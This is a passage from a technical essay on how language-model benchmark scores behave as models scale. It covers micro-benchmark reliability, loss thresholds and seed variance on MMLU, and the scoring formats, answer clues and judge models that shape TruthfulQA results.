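Wrong answer keys limit scores in a more predictable way. Suppose a share *e* of four-option questions has the wrong option marked as correct, and a model's own mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong options. A model with true accuracy *a* then scores

a(1 − e) + (1 − a) · e/3.

If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 94% and a guessing model still scores 25%. A true rise from 25% to 65% would appear as a rise from 25% to 61.8%. Random labelling errors therefore shrink a jump slightly and cannot create one. They matter more near the top of the scale, where a strong model can seem to have stopped improving because its remaining "mistakes" are errors in the key.

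### How small a test can be

Running every question on every model is expensive, so some developers use micro-benchmarks, small subsets meant to stand in for the full test. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used stored results from hundreds of models to check how well these subsets rank pairs of models. Their measure, the minimum detectable accuracy difference, is the smallest accuracy gap on the full test at which the subset ranks the better model first at least 80% of the time.

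With 10 random MMLU questions, this difference was 20 points. A method called tinyBenchmarks, which chooses questions to represent groups of similar ones, reduced it to 12.5 points. Random selection was competitive with the more sophisticated methods from about 250 questions, and at 500 the difference was 2 points for both random selection and tinyBenchmarks.

Yauney and colleagues also looked at 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. Most scored between 27% and 40%. With 10 or 25 questions, no method could reliably detect a difference smaller than 5 points, and 51% of the model pairs differed by 5 points or less. With 1,000 questions, most methods could detect a 2-point difference, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to rank reliably.

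Models are easier to tell apart when their sizes differ widely. With 100 questions, the gap was under 5 points in only 6.9% of comparisons between models of 6 to 8 billion parameters and models of about 70 billion, compared with 33.3% of comparisons among the smaller models. A micro-benchmark can therefore show that a 70-billion-parameter model is better, but is far less suited to locating a jump between closely spaced sizes.

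These figures set a lower standard than Miller's formula does. Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true gap of only about 0.84 standard errors, while detecting the gap 80% of the time with a 5% significance test requires 2.8 standard errors.

### Progress below the finest step

Noise scatters scores around their true value. A test also has limited resolution, because with *n* questions it cannot record a score between 0 and 1/*n*. Suppose a family's success rate on a programming task rises tenfold with each size, from 0.01% to 0.1%, 1% and 10%. On 100 problems, the first model scores zero 99% of the time, the second 90% and the third 37%. The fourth scores around 10%. The graph stays near zero and then rises suddenly, although each model has ten times the success rate of the one before. For the same reason, adding questions allowed Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo to measure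 above-zero arithmetic scores for small models.

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collect more answers to each question instead of adding questions. Their method, PassUntil, has the model keep answering a question until it has succeeded *r* times, where *r* is usually 1 or 2. If this takes *K* attempts, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. They stop after 100,000 attempts, which in principle lets them measure rates as low as about one in 100,000.

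The estimate is the rate that makes the observed result most probable (the maximum-likelihood estimate), but its average can be too high, which matters when the true rate is low. With *r* = 1 and a true rate of 1%, the average of 1/*K* is about 4.7%, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. For *r* of 2 or more, (*r* − 1)/(*K* − 1) avoids this bias.

To test whether the small rates could predict larger models, Hu and colleagues trained two series of base models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They assumed that the success rate follows

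PU = exp(−c · N^−α),

with *N* the number of parameters, which is the same form as the curve for long answers derived earlier. They fitted it to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the largest, either from the average over all questions or by fitting a curve to each question.

| Task (training data) | Actual success (%) | Predicted from the average (%) | Predicted by question (%) |
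|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval (mixed) | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding (mixed) | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie (mixed) | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the first forecast was off by just 0.05% of the actual value. The forecast for Emoji Movie, a task of naming films from emoji, was 19% too high. These predictions are still useful, because an ordinary test would have recorded almost nothing on the last two tasks. But they extend only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters, a much shorter distance than the gaps between model sizes in which the best-known jumps occurred.

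Some tasks departed from the formula even with better resolution. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks that required the model to learn an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt, with 20 questions each. On five of them, success rose faster and faster relative to the formula, a pattern they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues proved that a chain of reasoning steps, each following the formula, would bend the curve the other way, because the hardest step eventually limits the model's success. The observed bend would appear if a model had two ways of solving a task and the one that improved faster eventually took over. This explanation fits the curves, but the team did not look inside the models to check it.

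PassUntil does not work for multiple choice, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because a model that keeps guessing among four options soon picks the right one by chance. Small gains on such a test appear only as a score slightly above 25%, which takes many questions to detect. By Miller's formula with *V* = 0.25 × 0.75, a test of 100 questions can reliably detect only a model that scores at least 12 points above chance. A four-option test with as many questions as TruthfulQA can detect a lead of about 4 points, and one as long as MMLU can detect a lead of about 1 point.

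## Evidence that some jumps happen inside the models

The biggest jumps on MMLU are much too large to be due to chance, and some remain when testers replace right-or-wrong marking with a continuous score. According to the capability explanation, these jumps happen because the larger model can do something that the smaller one can't.

A jump supports this explanation only if it persists when the test changes. It should appear whether testers compare the letters or the text of the answers, whether they count right answers or use a continuous score, and on a larger set of new questions. If a jump appears only with letters, for example, the larger model may have learned little beyond letter binding.

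### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 base models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against training loss because loss reflects both a model's size and how long it trained. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They trained another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

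Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. When the team plotted scores against compute instead, the curves for different sizes separated on most tests. The twelve tests come in English and Chinese pairs:

| Task | English test | Chinese test | When scores improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts in a written answer | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | from the start |
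| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | below a loss of about 2.2 |
| School mathematics | GSM8K | GSM8K in translation | below a loss of about 2.2 |

On the exam and mathematics tests, all three larger models scored at the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The 28 smaller models all stayed close to the guessing level.

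A gradual rise beyond a loss threshold can still look like a jump between model sizes. If all the models in a family train on the same number of tokens, loss follows

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where *N* is the number of parameters, L∞ is the loss that would remain in an infinitely large model, and N₀ and *α* are constants. Suppose L∞ is 1.7, *α* is 0.3, and a family has three models, each ten times as large as the one before. If the middle model has a loss of 2.2, the smallest has 2.7 and the largest 1.95. Only the largest is past the threshold, so MMLU scores are flat between the first two sizes and then rise.

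The threshold of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides it into tokens. In the forecasting study by Snell and colleagues, MMLU scores rose above chance at a loss of 1.814. Du and colleagues found that loss also predicted the scores of LLaMA and Pythia models on other tests, but they couldn't check the MMLU threshold in those models because even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and Meta had not released versions of LLaMA from partway through training.

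The threshold remains when the scoring rule changes. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option rose above the guessing level at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards the guessing level of 0.75.

Du and colleagues think the same effect explains the smooth curves that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found for LaMDA. They suspect that the earlier team divided each Brier score by the number of options. Guessing would then score 0.25 on a task with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. If they are right, the smaller models had mostly become less confident in wrong answers.

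### Whether letter binding explains the same curves

If a model learned letter binding (matching each answer to its letter) at a loss of 2.2, its scores on MMLU and C-Eval would rise above chance at that same loss, under all three scoring rules. The TriviaQA results make this plausible, because the models were already recalling more and more facts while their MMLU scores stayed flat. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on small models for robots and other devices, gives more direct evidence. Early in training, letter scores on MMLU and C-Eval fluctuated a lot and stayed near 25%, while cloze scores on the same tests were smooth and clearly distinguished two training runs.

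Du and colleagues argue that the threshold comes from the difficulty of the questions. Like MMLU, RACE has multiple-choice exam questions, and its prompt included solved examples, yet RACE scores improved from the start. This is good evidence against letter binding if the models had to answer RACE questions by letter. But Du and colleagues describe the RACE and MMLU prompts only as similar, and Gopher's letter scores on the harder part of RACE were near chance for all but the largest model.

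Letter binding cannot explain the GSM8K results, since models write out their answers to those problems. But the GSM8K threshold could still come from the scoring rule. The solutions take several steps, so the earlier argument about long answers applies to them, and the team used continuous scores only on MMLU and C-Eval.

Loss thresholds also occur in simple tasks with no answer options, so an answer format is not needed to produce them. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to recall a sequence from earlier in the prompt and continue it. Larger models learned this from fewer training examples, but models of every size began to resume the sequence correctly at a loss of about 0.065. They could predict the item after that slightly earlier, at a loss just above 0.1. We can infer little about MMLU from these results.

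### Training runs that differ only in their random seed

Zhao and colleagues, whose experiment with Qwen2.5 models appeared earlier, found that training runs with the same design and data often produce quite different models, which shouldn't happen if loss fully determined a model's abilities. They trained small models from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

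At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters: those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly failed. As the models grew, the most common score jumped at one size, while the average score and the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy rose much more gradually. The clusters remained when the team replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring rule had not created them.

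In a hypothetical model family with five sizes, each run either succeeds and scores 60% or fails and scores 25%, so scores from a single run per size tend to jump.

| Size | Chance of success (%) | Average over many runs (%) | One run per size, family A (%) | One run per size, family B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5 | 26.8 | 25 | 25 |
| Second | 20 | 32.0 | 25 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 42.5 | 60 | 25 |
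| Fourth | 80 | 53.0 | 60 | 60 |
| Largest | 95 | 58.3 | 60 | 60 |

The average score never rises by more than 10.5 points between neighbouring sizes. But a developer who trains one model of each size has a 72% chance of seeing a single clean jump of 35 points, most likely at the third or fourth size (29% each). In most other cases, the score rises, falls and rises again.

The size at which the jump appears is therefore a poor estimate of the smallest model that could have learned the task. In the addition experiment, successful runs first appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. These were true minimums, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded.

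On a counting task, the average score across runs fell over part of the range as the models got wider, because fewer runs succeeded. The successful runs kept improving.

The Qwen2.5 experiment is closer to MMLU, but it provides limited evidence about knowledge. When MMLU practice questions made up 5% of the training data, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster of copies stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The copies near 0% failed to give valid answers, so the split was mainly between copies that had relearned the answer format and copies that had not, though some successful copies had also recovered some knowledge.

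With 10% practice questions, all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to model size. However, the larger model was trained for five passes through its data and the smaller one for only two, so longer training could also be the reason.

Their grammar experiment is better evidence of a difference in ability. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler wrong one. The test used sentences where the two rules give different answers. Models with three layers scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. These models had all learned to write questions, so the gap between 0% and 100% reflects which rule they learned.

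Studies of full training runs give mixed evidence. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty Pythia training runs, found that test scores were largely stable across seeds. But all the models scored at chance on the harder tests, including ARC-Challenge, so these tests could not reveal a split between successful and failed runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned to attend to the parts of the text that the task required. This links a sudden gain to a change inside the model, but the models studied were far too small to do well on MMLU.

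A model can also change abruptly without its scores on common tests changing. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that, during training, models switched back and forth between different ways of handling the paper's tasks. The switches were visible in the difference between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, while scores on ten common datasets remained stable.

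### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Wu and Lo found that an average can stay flat because scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. They split MMLU into ten equal groups of questions according to how well models below about 3 × 10²² FLOPs answered them, which is roughly where accuracy on the whole test starts to rise sharply. Below this point, scores on the easiest questions rose and then fell, while scores on the hardest fell and then rose. Above it, scores on both groups improved.

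In this small example, half the questions are easy and half are hard. The score is the simplified Brier score from earlier, −(1 − *p*)², where *p* is the correct option's share of the probability. Higher scores are better.

| Model | *p*, easy (%) | *p*, hard (%) | Score, easy | Score, hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 30 | 20 | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | −0.36 | −0.77 | −0.57 |
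| 3 | 30 | 20 | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.57 |
| 4 | 55 | 35 | −0.20 | −0.42 | −0.31 |
| 5 (largest) | 80 | 60 | −0.04 | −0.16 | −0.10 |

The average stays the same for three sizes and then rises sharply, although both groups change at every step.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that at first misleads somewhat larger models. One of their examples asks where heat doesn't flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The correct option is "cold to hot without external energy". The weaker models gave it an average of 18%, and gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question had no "doesn't". But ignoring the "doesn't" would not explain why they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever".

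A more basic problem is that the difficulty groups come from the same models whose scores the graphs show, so the opposing curves can appear even if the models' answers don't depend on the questions. Suppose a small model assigns 40% probability to A and 20% to each other letter, whatever the question. Every question with the answer A then counts as easy. If a somewhat larger model assigns 70% to A and 10% to each other letter, scores rise on the easy questions and fall on the hard ones. If the next model assigns 25% to every letter, both trends reverse.

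Some published examples fit this suspicion. One "easy" question asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, while one "hard" question asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score at least 80%. Asked which food comes from cacao seeds, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model assigned chocolate a probability of 71%. The 1-billion-parameter version assigned it 32%, the same as soy sauce. This drop seems unlikely to reflect a loss of knowledge.

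The opposing trends also depend on the measure. Accuracy on the hardest groups of questions fell to nearly zero and did not clearly recover. When the measure was the correct option's raw probability, the declines disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian tasks. ARC and HellaSwag did not show the pattern, but five BIG-bench tasks did to some degree, so it is not limited to MMLU. A fairer test would sort the questions using one set of models and plot the curves from another.

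The grouping may still help with forecasting, but it is weaker evidence for the capability explanation, because the opposing trends can come from changes in confidence as well as knowledge.

### Skills learned one at a time

Sudden gains on single tasks are compatible with a smooth fall in loss if a model learns many separate skills, each of which barely affects the loss. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a piece or lacks it. Training text uses some pieces much more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The share of predictions that need the *k*-th piece is

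pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1), with α > 0.

A model that has learned the first *n* pieces still does badly on predictions that need any of the rest. Adding up their shares gives the loss it could still remove:

L(n) − L∞ ∝ Σ k^−(α+1) over k > n ≈ n^−α / α.

If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, *n* grows in proportion to model size *N*, so the removable loss falls as N^−α, the smooth power law that researchers observe.

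Michaud and colleagues measured an *α* of about 0.083 in the Pythia models. At that value, a model with ten times as many parameters learns ten times as many skills, but its removable loss falls by only 17%. The thousandth skill matters for about one prediction in 22,000. Learning it hardly changes the loss but could raise a model from chance to a perfect score on a test that needs only that skill.

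The team tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each one, a network had to tell whether three specific positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others in the training data. As the networks or the training data grew, the networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law.

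The results on real text were less clear. For some tokens in the Pythia experiment, loss dropped at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues could explain this by assuming that most predictions use several skills, but they acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sudden drops could be due to the random seed.

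The shape of the loss curve cannot show whether some jumps happen inside the models, because other theories of learning also predict power laws. In the "domino" model from *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), for example, networks learn skills in sequence, and the time needed grows in proportion to the number of skills.

If the skill-by-skill account is right, scores on a test jump only when its questions depend on one skill, or on several that models learn at about the same size. MMLU questions draw on thousands of facts from 57 subjects, some of which appear in training text far more often than others. Models should therefore learn these facts over a wide range of sizes, so scores should rise gradually. A jump across the whole test is more likely to come from a skill that nearly all the questions share. Letter binding is an obvious candidate, and careful reading of the question could be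 another.

A test score can also jump without any skill appearing suddenly. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes earlier work in which an ability combines several skills that each improve smoothly, and emerges because their success rates multiply. The token probabilities in a long answer multiply in the same way. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) similarly found that models gradually built up useful internal features before they suddenly mastered a task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) warns that a sudden change on a task cannot show whether a model has learned one reusable skill or several partial ones.

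### What would prove a capability jump

To prove that a jump on MMLU reflects new knowledge or reasoning, researchers would need to train models of several closely spaced sizes on the same data, with several random seeds for each size. If most runs fail at one size and most succeed at the next, the jump doesn't depend on a lucky seed. If the odds of success change gradually with size, individual models may still gain the ability suddenly, but there is no particular size at which this happens.

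The models on both sides of the jump should also do well on the colour task, to rule out letter binding as the difference between them. The jump should then persist through every change of format, scoring rule and questions, and after every model has had the same practice on the format.

Evidence from inside the models would help identify the ability. If researchers found a component that develops in the successful runs, disabling it should lower those runs' MMLU scores without hurting their performance on the colour task. Copying its output into a failed run should raise that run's score, if the models are similar enough to allow this.

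No experiment described here meets all these conditions for MMLU. The easiest next step would be to run Du and colleagues' saved models on MMLU in the cloze format. If scores still stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, letter binding could not be the cause. If scores began rising steadily at a higher loss, the models had been gaining some of the knowledge before the jump.

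## Why TruthfulQA scores fall, stay flat or jump as models grow

On TruthfulQA, larger models have often scored lower than smaller ones. Yet Wei and colleagues list answering its questions as an ability that emerges suddenly, based on one result from Gopher. Both findings come from the same 817 questions, but the tests differed in how the questions were presented and how the answers were scored.

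### Questions chosen to mislead a model

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to measure imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. They expected larger models to do worse, a pattern they called inverse scaling, because a model that gets better at predicting human text should also get better at predicting human mistakes. A wrong answer to 1,241 × 123 is a different kind of error, since it shows that the model has not learned multiplication well enough, and more scale should help with that.

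The TruthfulQA researchers wrote questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, that some people would answer wrongly. They tested these on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. Having seen what misled the model, they wrote another 380 without testing them on it.

A person with internet access and about two minutes per question answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully. Another outside researcher, shown one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions, disagreed with the answer key on 7%. The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged it to be careful, was truthful on 58% of the questions. With an ordinary prompt, the same model was truthful on 20.4%.

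### Why larger models scored lower

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful, and so is a true remark that doesn't address the question. Lin and colleagues therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 explained what a mirror is, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. These are the GPT-3 results with the ordinary prompt:

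| Parameters | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) | Truthful but uninformative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 22.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 4.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 2.2 |

Truthfulness fell by 16.6 points from the smallest model to the largest, but only because uninformative answers became rarer. Answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 4 points, and about 20% of informative answers were truthful at every size. The larger models did give more false answers, which matters to anyone who relies on them, but the smaller ones had mostly avoided falsehoods by giving uninformative answers.

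That flat 20% needs an explanation, because larger models usually know more. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and on these versions truthfulness improved with size in every model family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. So the misconceptions, rather than the wording, seem to have kept the larger models from scoring higher.

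Using GPT-3 to filter some of the questions also affected the curve. Lin and colleagues graded each answer's truth from 0 to 1. On the 380 unfiltered questions, which they had not tested on GPT-3, its average went from 0.38 to 0.32, 0.26 and 0.28 as model size increased. The averages for the whole test imply about 0.29, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.14 on the filtered questions. The drop in the whole-test average between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters therefore comes entirely from questions selected because the largest model did badly on them. But selection can't explain the whole decline, because the GPT-Neo/J models, which weren't used for filtering, also fell from 0.38 at 125 million parameters to 0.29 at 6 billion on the unfiltered questions.

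### Four ways to score the same questions

Each question comes with several true and several false reference answers, and testers use them in different ways.

| Version | What the model must do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | Prefer the one true option to all the false ones | 22.6% |
| MC2 | Give most of the probability to the true answers | No fixed level |
| Two-option version (2025) | Prefer a true answer to one false answer | 50% |
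| Generated answers | Write an answer that a person or a judge model finds truthful | No fixed level |

The original MC1 uses the cloze format without correcting for length. According to *TruthFlow* (2025), the model earns a point if the best true answer has the highest total log-probability. Rae and colleagues report 2 to 13 options per question, so random guessing scores 22.6%.

MC2 uses all the reference answers. If *p(a)* is the probability of the whole answer *a*, the score on a question is

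MC2 = Σ p(true answers) / [Σ p(true answers) + Σ p(false answers)].

A model that spreads its probability evenly over all the answers scores 50% on a question with three true and three false answers, but 29% on one with two true and five false. As in MC1, longer answers are at a disadvantage because the formula doesn't correct for length.

MC2 can also fall and then rise as a model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. Suppose a hypothetical model family is tested on a question with three true and three false answers, and one of the false answers is a popular misconception.

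| Model | Misconception (%) | Best true answer (%) | Each of the other four (%) | MC2 (%) | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 | none |
| 2 | 60 | 8 | 8 | 24 | false |
| 3 | 36 | 32 | 8 | 48 | false |
| 4 | 32 | 36 | 8 | 52 | true |
| 5 (largest) | 8 | 60 | 8 | 76 | true |

The smallest model scores twice as high as the second, although it cannot distinguish true answers from false ones. The second model has learned to give the misconception a high probability because people often repeat it. Between the third and fourth models, MC2 rises by only 4 points, but the most probable answer changes from false to true, so a test that counts only the top choice would show a jump.

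This effect could explain why the decline also appeared in the multiple-choice results from 2021, where a model can't avoid the question. Lin and colleagues scored those results with the MC2 formula, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo/J was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter version. No model did significantly better than guessing.

Generated answers have to be judged true or false, and the method varies between studies. Lin and colleagues used human judges for their main results and also trained GPT-judge, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, on about 22,000 answers labelled true or false. Its labels matched human verdicts on 90% to 96% of answers in most of their tests. *TruthFlow* uses GPT-4 to decide whether a reply is closer to the correct or the incorrect reference answers. *No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes scores that compare a reply's similarity to the nearest true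 reference with its similarity to the nearest false one. Results from different judges are therefore hard to plot on one curve.

### The Gopher jump

Wei and colleagues reported that the smaller Gopher models did no better than chance on TruthfulQA, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20 points above chance. This is consistent with the largest model's MC1 score of 43.7% with ten solved examples in the prompt. On a test of 817 questions, a lead that large can't be due to luck.

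Without solved examples, the same model scored 29.5%, 7 points above guessing. Two thirds of its lead over guessing therefore depended on the examples. Lin and colleagues had intended the test to be used without examples, because they suspected that examples would make a model look more truthful than it is in practice. A model can learn from examples how to answer in the required form, but also what the test's true answers tend to look like.

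The answer format is another reason to doubt that a jump in scores reflects a jump in truthfulness. Rae and colleagues listed the options with letters instead of using the original MC1 method. They used the same format on RACE-h, where Gopher's scores also stayed flat and then jumped. A model that can't yet match answers to letters, like the smaller Chinchilla models described earlier, scores near chance on this version of TruthfulQA whether or not it has learned the misconceptions.

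Letter binding could thus keep scores flat where other families show a decline, until a model can use the letters and its score jumps. Scoring the Gopher models by answer text instead of by letter would test this. If the smaller models then scored below the guessing level, or their scores fell with size, their flat letter scores had hidden the effect of the misconceptions.

280 billion parameters is not a general threshold. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and took about as much compute to train as Gopher. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that it scored 43.6% without examples, 58.5% with five and 66.7% with ten. The paper concludes that better modelling of the training text alone can improve results on TruthfulQA. These scores are evidence against the idea that imitation always makes larger models less truthful, although part of Chinchilla's lead could come from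 handling the format better.

### What instruction tuning changes

Instruction tuning can raise the truthfulness score by making a model more cautious. Comparing two prompts gives an idea of how large this effect can be. With the more careful prompt, the largest GPT-3 answered 58.1% of the questions truthfully instead of 20.4%, but answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. Nearly all the gain came from uninformative answers. If tuning made the larger models in a family more willing to say "I don't know", their truthfulness scores could jump in the same way without any gain in knowledge.

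Tuning can also reverse the decline in scores as models grow. Anthropic trained a set of early models to behave as if they always had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Lin and colleagues report that these models improved with size at the upper end of the range, as did OpenAI's InstructGPT models, but that Anthropic's models without this training repeated the decline. The training was the main difference between the two sets of Anthropic models. But the improvement was slow. A straight line through the InstructGPT results reached only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, though Lin and colleagues expected real progress to be faster.

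Progress was much faster. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Lin, Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably close to human performance on the two-option version. It also reports that base models now seem to improve with scale, so tuning can't be the only reason the decline disappeared. But base models still score well below chat models with similar scores on tests such as MMLU, which suggests that tuning improves truthfulness specifically.

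That addition might be a general habit of checking claims or training against the particular misconceptions on the test. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, and Lin, Chua and Evans acknowledge that developers may use them, or questions inspired by them, as a target during tuning. Accidental exposure is harder to interpret because the public file contains both true and false answers, so a model that only memorised its text would assign both a higher probability. A model that learned which answers are labelled "correct" could score highly without being any more truthful on other subjects. Comparing scores on the public questions with scores on new questions about other misconceptions, at every model size, would reveal this advantage.

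The marking program may also be unable to read some replies from instruction-tuned models. Such replies can become rare from one model size to the next, as the earlier results for SmolLM2 and EuroLLM showed. If unreadable replies count as wrong, TruthfulQA scores will jump even if the models' knowledge hardly changes.

Judge models cause a different problem for chat models, which tend to write long, qualified answers. GPT-judge often misclassified such answers. It classified 89.5% of the human participant's answers correctly, whereas marking every answer true would have been correct for 94%. A judge trained mostly on the answers of untruthful models may therefore score a truthful model too low.

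### Clues in the options

When testers show the options as a list, a model can use clues unrelated to the facts. On one MC1 question, about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", three options mention drugs and the fourth says the song is about the loss of innocence in children. Only one option can be correct, so the one that stands out is a good guess. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules like this could in theory reach 79.6% on MC1 without using the questions. A working version scored about 67%.

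Lin, Chua and Evans responded with the two-option version, which pairs a true answer with a false one that expresses the misconception. They tried to keep the two similar in length and form. *Truth Neurons* (2025) uses this version with a prompt that labels the answers A and B in random order and asks for only the letter. The official file has 790 pairs, because 27 of the original questions have no suitable false answer.

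Models' scores on the two versions agreed closely, and nearly all models did better with two options. Lin, Chua and Evans took this as a sign that the models had not exploited the extra options much. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because guessing earns 50% on the new version. Suppose a model knows the same share of the answers in both versions and guesses the rest when given two options. Its MC1 score will be higher only if clues in the longer list let it solve more than half of the questions it doesn't know, so moderate use of clues would not show up in this comparison.

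In the new version too, an answer's wording hints at whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using six features of their wording, such as the number of words, hedges and negations (*Judging by the Cover*, 2026). Without seeing the question, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature, because 25% of the true answers open with a negation and only 6% of the false ones do. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. This is partly unavoidable, since the truthful reply to a question about a superstition is often that nothing happens.

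A language model can find more of these clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer from the options alone. It scored 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. The same method reached only 39% on MMLU, where guessing earns 25%. These scores show how much information the options contain, though an ordinary model may not use all of it. They also mean that training on some of TruthfulQA's answers can raise scores on the rest of the test without making a model more truthful.

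To reduce the clues, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most helped their classifier, which left 476 pairs and cut its accuracy to 52.2%. They then ranked 14 openly released models, from very small ones to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on the full and reduced sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order, compared with an average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. So the clues the classifier used do not seem to explain most of the ranking of these models. The reduced set could still contain clues that involve the question as well as the answer.

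### The number and kind of false alternatives

A model's score also depends on how many forms the false answer can take. Suppose half the training texts that answer a question give the correct answer and half repeat the same misconception in the same words. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives each answer a probability of 50%. If the second half is instead split evenly among ten different errors, each error gets only 5%. The correct answer is now more likely than any single error, although its own probability is still 50%.

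Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, measured this effect in small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. The incorrect solutions followed between one and ten false rules. Pair accuracy is the share of problems on which the model prefers the correct solution to one incorrect solution. The other measure is the correct solution's share of the probability when all the possible incorrect ones count together, as in MC2. These are the results for models with 3.5 million parameters:

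| False rules | Pair accuracy (%) | Correct solution's share of probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| 2 | 79.1 | 47.8 |
| 3 | 83.1 | 41.8 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 41.9 |
| 10 | 90.1 | 38.7 |

Pair accuracy jumps by 32 points when a second false rule appears, while the share of probability barely changes. In an earlier version of the study, Krestnikov treated this jump as the main evidence about why models prefer correct answers, but withdrew that interpretation after measuring the share.

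The two measures also change differently as models grow. When the errors were random, pair accuracy at 3.5, 12, 26 and 86 million parameters was 71.7%, 84.1%, 89.2% and 87.4%, so even the smallest model seemed to favor the correct solution. The correct solution's share was 18.6%, 31.6%, 44.1% and 59.0%, passing 50% only at the largest size. Part of that rise reflects better learning of the training text, because the small models assigned probability to errors that never occurred in it.

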